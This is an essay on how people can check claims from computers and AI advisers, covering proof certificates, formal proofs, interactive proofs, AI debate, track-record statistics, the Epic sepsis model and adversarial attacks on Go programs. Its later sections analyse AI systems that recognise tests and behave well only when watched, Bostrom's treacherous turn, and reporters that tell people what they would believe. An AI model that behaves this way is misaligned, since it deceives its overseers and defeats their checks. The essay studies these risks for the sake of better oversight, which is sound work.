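The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two random 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second. Nobody has published a method that could recover the primes from the product alone within a lifetime on any existing computer. Some internet encryption depends on this difficulty.

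The pair of factors is a certificate. It works even if a broken program or an enemy supplies it, because multiplying a wrong pair gives the wrong number. Somebody who multiplies 89 by 97 is checking this answer, so the source's average performance doesn't matter. A hospital that relies on a track record, by contrast, has to worry about whether tomorrow's patients will resemble those in the test.

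Some fields offer far more of these checks than others. The research organisation Epoch AI collects unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer could check, because judging ordinary research papers takes much work and even experts make mistakes. According to its *FrontierMath* page, the first set leans towards number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), where its compilers happened to find the most suitable problems.

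### The four-colour theorem

A coloured map is another simple certificate. If a program colours the counties of England with four colours, anyone can look along each border and confirm that no two neighbours match. But showing that four colours are enough for *every* possible map takes a proof, because there are infinitely many maps and no picture could cover them all.

Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kempe's general plan survived, however, and later proofs follow it:

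1. Suppose that some map needs more than four colours, and take the smallest such map.
2. Draw up a list of small groups of regions, called configurations, such that this map must contain at least one of them.
3. Show that each configuration is *reducible*. This means that if a map contains it, one can shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original.
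4. The smallest exception therefore has a four-colouring after all, which is a contradiction, so no exception exists.

Kempe's list was short enough to check by hand, but his method failed for a region with five neighbours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken avoided this problem by using a list of nearly 1,500 larger configurations, and used computers at the University of Illinois to show that each was reducible. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* describes the suspicion that followed. Some people wondered whether a surge of electricity might have made the computer skip the one configuration that would have ruined the proof. Others complained that the argument amounted to "the computer says", and according to experimentalmath.info some asked how this differed from believing a theorem because the great mathematician John von Neumann says so.

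The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in his 1979 paper *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning that they can read it through and see that each step follows. No mathematician had done this for the part of the four-color theorem's proof that a computer carried out.

He illustrated the point with a parable. On Mars, mathematics develops much as it did on Earth until a genius called Simon arrives. Simon first proves new results in the usual way, but then starts writing that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it himself. He does this at first for minor technical steps and later for whole theorems. Other Martians manage to prove only some of his results themselves, but his prestige is so great that they accept them all, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way to establish a theorem.

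Tymoczko thought that the Martians were no longer really doing mathematics, and that an appeal to a computer has the same form as an appeal to Simon. He still accepted the four-colour theorem, because people have good evidence that computers are reliable. But that evidence comes from engineering and experience, so he concluded that knowledge of the theorem rests partly on experiment. If he was right, mathematicians had changed what counts as a proof.

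Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the means of checking one. People need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. A computer extends what they can check. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to treat all mathematical truths as *a priori*, or independent of experience, however people arrive at them, although he also proposed a new category between a conjecture and a theorem. Tyler Burge later compared relying on a computer to accepting another person's word. A mathematician needs eyes to read a colleague's result, but what she sees on the page is not her evidence that the theorem is true. Burge thought the same could hold for a computer's result, so someone who relies on it could still have *a priori* knowledge.

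For someone deciding whether to believe the theorem, that debate matters less than whether anyone could catch a mistake. The computer had an advantage over Simon because other mathematicians could write their own programs and compare results. One team did so in the 1990s with a simpler proof that needed only 633 configurations, but nobody can repeat a calculation that Simon did in his head. Kempe's mistake also shows that experts can read a whole proof and miss a flaw for more than a decade.

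### How Gonthier checked the whole proof

The 1990s proof of the four-color theorem still relied on a program that nobody could check by reading. Georges Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that 137 of the 633 configurations each required about 20 million cases. Running the program again would reveal a passing electrical fault, but it would repeat any mistake the programmer had made. Gonthier considered a programmer's mistake more likely than an electrical fault.

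His solution was a *formal proof*, which spells out every logical step in a language that a computer can check. In 2000 he and his colleagues wrote one for part of the program, using a system called Coq. They had proved that the program matched their description of what it should do, but not that the description was right. To settle that, they formalised the entire proof of the theorem, including the parts that earlier mathematicians had argued in words, and finished in 2005.

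People still have to trust the program that checks the formal proof. But that program is much simpler than the search it checks, and it runs on many other proofs, so Gonthier argues that experience can show whether it works. On this view, people therefore still need a track record for the checker, but not for the system that found the answer.

Because they had to make every step explicit, Gonthier's team also unexpectedly found simpler arguments and some new mathematics, including what seemed to be a new way to define when a map can lie flat on a plane. Writing the certificate helped them understand why the theorem holds, in a way that only running the checker would not.

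Mathematicians are certain that the four-colour theorem is true, but some are still looking for a better reason why. In March 2026 six mathematicians and computer scientists posted another computer proof, with 8,202 configurations. It led to a much faster way of colouring large maps, but is in some ways more complicated than the earlier proofs. One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer and would never stop thinking about it.

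### Machine-written proofs in 2026

Formal proofs used to take so much human work that mathematicians rarely wrote them. AI systems can now write them, often in Lean, a language and proof checker similar to Coq. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, reports that the release contains 249 pages of mathematics and a Lean certificate for each result.

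In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem that asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports the company's figures of about 88 hours for the model to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. A reader can check whether the Lean proof is valid by running the checker on the finished code, without repeating either step.

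A much larger release followed on October 6, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain mistakes.

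OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Few manuscripts were withdrawn, but nobody knows how many mistakes remain in those that neither a person nor a program has checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

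The release also showed how slowly people check results when they have no certificate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found it overwhelming to read even the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, since computers can check formal proofs much faster than people can read the papers.

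OpenAI then went almost as far as Simon. On October 26 it said that its model had proved part of another million-dollar problem, namely that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics depends, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct first, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee's caution is reasonable. But until OpenAI publishes the proof, other mathematicians are in the Martians' position, with a remarkable claim from a source that has often been right and nothing they can check.

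### What a proof checker leaves open

When Lean accepts a proof, people can be very confident that the formal statement follows from the rules of logic and the usual axioms, but they still have to check whether the statement matches what they meant.

A small convention can make a formal statement mean something other than what its writer intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a quantity *a* is never smaller than *b*, and writes this as *a* − *b* ≥ 0. That statement is true whatever *a* and *b* are, so Lean will accept a proof of it, but the proof doesn't show which is larger. The same problem is worse outside mathematics. A hospital might ask for a proof that its prescribing software never recommends two drugs that interact, but software that never recommends any drug would meet that requirement.

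The formal statement is usually far easier to read than the proof, so a certificate still saves a lot of work. But someone who understands both the formal language and the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

A different gap can open between a formal proof and the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a simple example. Take the expression

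*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

and the claim that it is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The researchers gave a chatbot a faulty argument that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which is −1 when *x* is 0. They asked it to write that argument in Lean. It wrote a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

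Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives (successive rates of change) of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code supports the theorem itself. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

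They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language, and that this task is, in a precise sense, harder than the halting problem (telling whether any given program will ever stop). People can still translate particular texts well, as Gonthier's team did.

The mismatch matters less to someone who needs only the theorem, because they can rely on the Lean proof once they have read its formal statement. A mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper has to check the paper too, since Lean checked only the formal proof. Certificates therefore do little for those who want people to learn from machines, unless somebody also explains the reasoning.

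### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no certificate short enough to write down, but a person may still be able to check them by asking questions. For example, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, her friend can always tell. If they are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. Ten correct answers in a row are therefore strong evidence that the balls differ, even though she still cannot see the colours.

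This is an *interactive proof*, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier*, who asks questions and makes some random choices. A good procedure has two properties:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with some small probability, whatever strategy it uses.

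Soundness is a much stronger guarantee than high average accuracy. A system that is right 99 times in 100 may be wrong every time on one kind of question. A sound checking procedure limits the chance of accepting any given false claim, even if the system making the claim is trying to deceive.

Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a practical example in the 1970s. Suppose a machine claims to have multiplied two square tables of numbers, or matrices, *A* and *B*, and says the answer is *C*. For matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the ordinary method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds's test takes far fewer steps:

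1. Pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones, after the machine has given its answer.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject the answer if the two results differ.

Each of the three multiplications by a column takes about *n*² steps. With a thousand rows, one test takes about 3 million steps, compared with a billion for the full multiplication.

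Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the machine gets the last number wrong and says 51. There are four equally likely choices of *r*:

| Random column *r* | *A* × (*B* × *r*) | *C* × *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
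| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The test catches the mistake half the time, and it does at least this well for every wrong product. To see why, let *D* be the difference *AB* − *C*. If the answer is wrong, *D* has at least one entry *d* that is not zero. The answer passes only if *D* × *r* is zero in every row. Fix all of *r* except the one number that multiplies *d*. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the row's total by *d*, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero. Each test therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. Five independent tests all miss it with probability at most

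(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

and twenty miss it less than once in a million. A correct product always passes.

Freivalds's test works because a single wrong entry makes about half of the possible tests fail. Most arguments do not have this property. Suppose an organiser spot-checks a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the broken requirement, she has to check 95 of them. In the early 1990s computer scientists showed how to rewrite a formal proof so that any mistake shows up in many places and a few random checks will probably find it. Nobody knows how to do that for an ordinary argument about a patient or a policy.

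### When the person checking makes mistakes

The standard theory assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes, which is reasonable for a computer but not for a tired doctor. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to a person who questions a large language model about a claim and may make mistakes while checking the replies. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

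Suppose the person does Freivalds's test by hand and makes a slip in 2 percent of the tests. In the worst case, every slip lets a wrong product through, so a wrong product passes each test with probability at most 0.52. It passes five in a row with probability at most

0.52⁵ ≈ 0.038,

which is only slightly worse than 1/32. The effect on correct products is larger. If every slip makes a correct product appear wrong, it survives five tests with probability

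0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90,

and twenty tests with probability of only about 0.67. More checks protect against false claims, but they also give a careless reviewer more chances to reject a true one. In this case the reviewer should simply redo any test that fails before rejecting the answer.

Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks keep both kinds of error within chosen limits. They also show that several small checks can meet those limits when one large check requiring the same total effort cannot, because people make fewer mistakes on easy tasks. In their example, five random tests of a matrix product meet the limits, but multiplying the matrices directly does not. This result depends on how hard they assumed each task to be, which they did not measure on people.

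Their simulations had no human participants either. One language model defended answers to difficult exam questions while another questioned it. For some pairs of models, the answers that the second model accepted unchanged were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not. When the researchers told the first model to defend wrong answers, the second rejected most of them. These results give some evidence about how models question one another, but they cannot show how often a doctor or a judge would make a mistake.

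The guarantee also needs a known limit on how often a single check passes a false claim. Freivalds's test has such a limit, but asking a chatbot "are you sure?" does not. Establishing the limit is usually the hard part of applying the guarantee.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to check claims that have no ready-made test. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. Each system looks for flaws in the other's case, and the researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. The judge does not have to follow either case in full. For example, if one system says that a patient should not have a drug because of a kidney problem, and the other says that the test results show no such problem, the judge only has to look at the results.

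In one experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of an image. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89 percent of the time when two systems took turns revealing pixels to support different answers.

In a later experiment, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story, and the judges could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with language models as debaters. Human judges got 88 percent right after debates,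 compared with 60 percent when they had only the question.

These judges had an unusually simple weakness. They had not read the story, so a genuine quotation could supply what they lacked. The cardiologists in the ECG study already had the whole tracing, so quoting from it would not have helped them. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate did not reliably improve on giving the judge no advice.

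Experiments with human debaters had already revealed a serious problem. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments whose flaw nobody can locate. One debater argues for a false conclusion in, say, 100 plausible steps. The other knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from separate evidence, so at least one step must be wrong, but cannot say which. The judge can check any step and will probably find nothing wrong. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

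Splitting the work among several judges does not solve this by itself. In another experiment from 2020, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments this way, but their judgments of single steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

Researchers have since looked for rules of debate that would favour the honest side, and Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one set in 2025. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each of these is to be true. The second system does not have to find the false step, only to give probabilities that the first cannot show to be wrong. The three researchers proved that an honest system can win without using much more computing than its opponent, but only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Their proof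 therefore does not cover arguments in which each of many steps has to hold exactly, and many long arguments may be of this kind.

More recently, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI systems debate than after hearing one adviser. This task is closer to real advice than a quiz about a story, but the researchers chose claims with accepted answers so that they could score the results. For now, debate seems better than listening to one possibly dishonest adviser, but it does not give an advisee the kind of assurance that checking a multiplication does.

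### Advice that carries no certificate

Most clinical advice can't be checked with a simple calculation like multiplying 89 by 97. When the ECG network flags a patient, no additional output from it would let the doctor verify the risk that day. Zhang and colleagues restrict their theory to statements that are either true or false, and "this patient should start antibiotics now" may be neither until somebody has weighed the risks.

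People can often check parts of an AI's advice without following its reasoning. A doctor can confirm that a dose is right for the patient's weight and that the guideline the system cites exists. A general can check whether the trucks have enough fuel for a recommended plan of attack, and a finance minister can check the arithmetic behind a proposal to raise the retirement age. These checks are worth making because they take little effort and catch mistakes. But advice can pass all of them and still be bad, because the general cannot check how the enemy will respond, and the minister cannot calculate whether it is fair to make manual labourers work longer.

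An adviser can sometimes make a verdict checkable by adding a prediction. If the machine at the flooded mine had predicted that the miners were in shaft A and would tap back if someone tapped on the pipe, the rescuers could have found out in a minute whether to believe it. A doctor who orders another test after a warning is looking for a similar check. Without a prediction they can test, people have to rely on the system's record, or try to train the system to report the information it has and then find a way to test whether it does.

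## How much a record of success can prove

A record can be long and spotless and still be weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a system has recommended drug doses in 3,000 cases, and none of the doses has killed anyone. If the true rate of fatal errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of a clean record this long is

(1 − *p*)^3000.

If the death rate is 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no deaths in 3,000 cases is about 5 percent. Any higher rate would make that record even less likely, so statisticians put the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at about 1 in 1,000. After *n* cases without a death, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A hospital would need about three million such cases to bring the bound down to one in a million.

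If the hospital uses the system 50 times a day, one death per 1,000 uses would mean about 18 deaths a year. The clean record gives no reason to expect that many, but it doesn't rule them out.

The same 3,000 cases are plenty to measure ordinary accuracy. If the system chose the best dose in 97 percent of them, its true accuracy on such cases is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of that. So people can learn that a system is usually right long before they learn how often it makes a ruinous mistake.

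How low the disaster rate has to be depends on the stakes. Let *g* be what the advisee gains in an ordinary case by following the system instead of choosing a safe option, and let *L* be the cost of a disaster. Following the system pays on average only if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, or *p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If a disaster does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary case does good, following the advice is beneficial on average only if *p*, the chance of disaster in each case, is below about 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 cases without a disaster. Averages are also a poor guide for someone who could not recover from a single disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 per decision, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one is about 37 percent.

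These figures can be too pessimistic. Pharmacists may know that the software cannot recommend more than a safe maximum, which would justify a much lower estimate of the risk than the count alone. And if doctors make a fatal dosing error in about one in 200 cases, 3,000 cases without one are strong evidence that the system is safer than they are. But for some decisions, such as whether to treat a missile warning as real, nobody has thousands of cases by which to judge either the system or the people it would replace.

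The figures can also understate the risk if the cases are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases come from ten hospitals, and a fatal error happens only where the hospital's software records allergies in an unusual way. The record then contains only ten independent observations. If none of the ten hospitals has the problem, the upper bound on the share of all hospitals that have it is about 26 percent.

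All these calculations assume that the next case resembles the past ones. It may differ if the system is used on a new group of patients, if somebody is looking for the system's weaknesses, or if the system behaves differently when people are testing it.

### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a system was tested and those on which people use it. A warning system for sepsis is a well-documented example of a system whose record failed to carry over. Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of American hospitals, developed the model and released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually read, but it was proprietary, and doctors saw a risk score that the software updated every 15 minutes.

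*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored 63 percent on the ranking test used for the ECG network, where guessing scores 50 percent. Epic had reported scores of 76 to 83 percent.

The model raised an alert in 18 percent of hospital stays. Wong and colleagues found that it still missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company pointed to 183 flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time and whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but these patients made up only 7 percent of the sepsis cases.

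Much of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's came from different definitions of success, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought it measured something that mattered less to patients.

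A later Michigan study, by the computer scientist Jenna Wiens and colleagues, measured how much this mattered. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the entire stay, 62 percent when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares its accuracy at that early stage to a coin toss. Wiens suspects that some of the data the model used reflected doctors' own suspicions, which would mean that part of the model's apparent success was due to the doctors.

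This case gives some support to people who insist on reasons. The original model treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, and a doctor who could read it might have asked whether it was just reflecting her colleagues' opinion. But she could not have learned from the formula how far its accuracy would fall, which researchers needed patient records to measure.

The model's accuracy also varied from place to place. In outside evaluations, its score on the ranking test ranged from 47 to 83 percent, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught about 15 percent of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

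Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company began work on it in February 2021, before Wong and colleagues published their results, and that it adopted the international definition of sepsis. Hospitals can adjust the new model using data from their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 82 to 92 percent of the time and did better than the old version at all four. The new version is also a more complex kind of model, so in this case the model that was harder to understand had the better record.

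The same score still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, doctors in Michigan would have to respond to scores of 14 or more, while doctors at Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait for a score of 37. At those thresholds, only 13 percent of flagged patients in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25 percent at Emory. A hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

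### Amateurs who can beat the best Go programs

A system's average performance on past cases can be badly misleading when people try to deceive it, as they do with systems that screen tax returns, loan applications and e-mail. Software that detects sepsis is different in this respect, because patients don't try to evade detection.

Go programs had one of the most impressive records in AI. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. One opponent won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo was set to play well above human strength, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, but it was bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it.

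The strategy that beat KataGo also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win without a computer's help. Scientific American quotes Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, as saying that they now call such programs "typically superhuman".

KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but very few contained the positions in which it failed. In *Beyond the Board*, its developer explains that it therefore had too little data to learn them well. If such a position turned up in one ordinary game in 100,000, a test of 3,000 ordinary games would miss it about 97 percent of the time. But an opponent who knows how to reach the position can produce it in almost every game, so the program's failure rate depends on who it plays.

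Repairs have helped less than one might expect. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three:

- *Training on known failures.* After KataGo had practised positions from the original attack, it never lost to the original opponent. With further training, that opponent won 92 percent of its games again, using a slightly different version of its strategy.
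- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* After nine rounds, the program rarely lost to the opponents it had trained against. A new opponent, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing, beat it in 81 percent of games at a moderate setting.
- *A different kind of neural network.* The researchers wanted to know whether the design of the usual network caused the problem. New attacks beat the replacement too.

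The repairs made attacks harder but did not stop them. Against a KataGo network from May 2024, the best new opponent won 56 percent of games when the program searched deeply, far below the original success rate. People find the new versions of the attack no harder to defend against than the old one.

According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, its developers were still correcting blind spots in 2025. No published test appears to show that a later network withstands opponents trained specifically against it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he had said beforehand that humans could not beat AI in an even game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his deciding win as calm play for territory, which is ordinary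 good Go, so the match is little evidence of whether the blind spots remain. It does suggest that some analysts had overestimated the gap in ordinary play, since they thought he might need six stones and he won with two.

KataGo's record is still a very good reason to take its advice in a normal game, but it gives little reason to bet on the program against someone who has studied its mistakes.

### An adviser that can recognise a test

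An adviser with aims of its own might give good advice while people are testing it and bad advice later, when it has more to gain, much as some drivers slow down only for speed cameras. Even a long record of good advice would then not be a fair sample of its future advice. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that leading AI models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave differently when they do.

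Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that an adviser is strategic, like the driver. If the adviser recognises every test, it will pass them all whether it is honest or strategic. By Bayes's rule, the chance that it is strategic therefore stays at 10 percent, whether it has passed 3,000 tests or three million.

Suppose instead that a strategic adviser would mistake one test in 1,000 for real use and misbehave. It would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5 percent of the time, so a clean record would reduce the 10 percent chance that the adviser is strategic to about half a percent. Tests that a system cannot distinguish from real use are therefore very useful. But a cautious adviser could pass even very realistic tests if it misbehaved only when the stakes were high and it was almost certain that nobody was testing it.

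The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". John Danaher, summarising his own paper for the think tank IEET, compares Bostrom's argument to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion.

Critics of belief in God often point to terrible suffering that seems to serve no purpose. They infer that some of it probably serves none, which a good and all-powerful God would not allow. Sceptical theists reply that God would know vastly more than people do, so people's failure to see a purpose is no evidence that there isn't one.

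If God may have reasons beyond human understanding for allowing suffering, as this answer claims, he may also have such reasons for lying, and believers can no longer assume scripture is true. Someone who finds an injured child tied to a tree could not be sure she ought to help, because the child's suffering might be necessary for some greater good.

Danaher thinks Bostrom makes a similar move. Other people propose testing a powerful AI system in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that a system much cleverer than its testers could fake good behaviour. Danaher argues that, if this is right, people should be deeply suspicious of all good behaviour by such systems. He thinks one could either take this as a sign that Bostrom's reasoning has gone wrong, or accept it and worry even more than Bostrom does, perhaps enough to shut down AI projects.

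In the original paper, Danaher suggested that IBM's Watson, a program that won a quiz show, might already be pretending to be less capable than it was. The researcher Kaj Sotala objected that people know enough about how such systems work to be confident that they are not doing this. Danaher accepted the objection, but he still doubts that anyone would recognise when a system began to deceive.

Sotala's objection points to an important difference between an AI system and God. People can examine the system, change what information it gets and compare it with weaker versions, but they can do none of this with God. They also have a specific reason to suspect the system, since it would have a motive to behave well under observation if it had hidden aims. A bank inspector who arrives unannounced is suspicious in this way without doubting everything she sees. So I don't think Bostrom's argument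 leads to general scepticism. But good behaviour becomes weaker evidence about a system's aims as the system gets better at recognising tests and people understand less about how it works.

If a system's supporters defend every recommendation that looks terrible by saying there must be reasons nobody can understand, no result could count against the system, and its successes cannot count for much either. Anyone who relies on its record therefore has to decide beforehand what would count as a failure.

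### Reporting the truth, or what people would believe

A system without hidden aims can still build up a misleading record, because its training may have taught it to tell people what they would believe anyway. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. They called it *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to report information it has learned and uses but does not normally state.

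"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show after any series of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The footage would look normal, but to predict it, the system might have worked out what the thief was doing.

Its owners want to ask whether the diamond is still there. They therefore train a second program, the *reporter*, to read the system's internal state and answer questions. They train it on cases where they know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

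| What happened | What people watching would believe | Reporter that translates the system's information | Reporter that predicts what people would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | It is there | "There" | "There" |
| A thief took it in plain view | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief took it and faked the footage | It is there | "Gone" | "There" |

The reporters disagree only in the last row. The owners cannot use that case for training, because they don't know the right answer. If they include it by mistake, they will mark "there" as correct, which rewards the wrong reporter. More examples of the first two rows will not help, since both reporters get them all right. People who check the answers afterwards will have the same problem, so both reporters will build up the same excellent record.

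It is hard to predict which reporter training would produce. Translation could be difficult if the system relies on concepts that people lack, whereas predicting what people believe requires only a model of people. That model might take a lot of computing, so the owners could try rewarding reporters that use less. The Alignment Research Center considered this and many other remedies, and for each it described a possible system on which the remedy would fail. In early 2022 it held a contest that drew 197 proposals. It paid for the most promising ideas, but none was a complete solution.

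The researchers set a severe standard because they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case they could imagine. A method that worked on most real systems would still be valuable, and other researchers have looked for one.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid human answers altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method looks inside a language model for a pattern that assigns a probability *p*₁ to a statement and *p*₂ to its negation, and chooses the pattern that makes

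(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

as small as possible. The first part is zero if the probabilities add up to one. The second is there to prevent the method from assigning one half to everything. On average, the resulting answers were about four percentage points more accurate than those the models gave when asked directly. They also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers.

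But "people would believe this" can also be true of a statement and false of its negation, so it can satisfy the formula perfectly. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that the same holds for almost any yes-or-no property. When they added one of two random words to the end of each text, the method often detected which word had been added instead of whether the statement was true.

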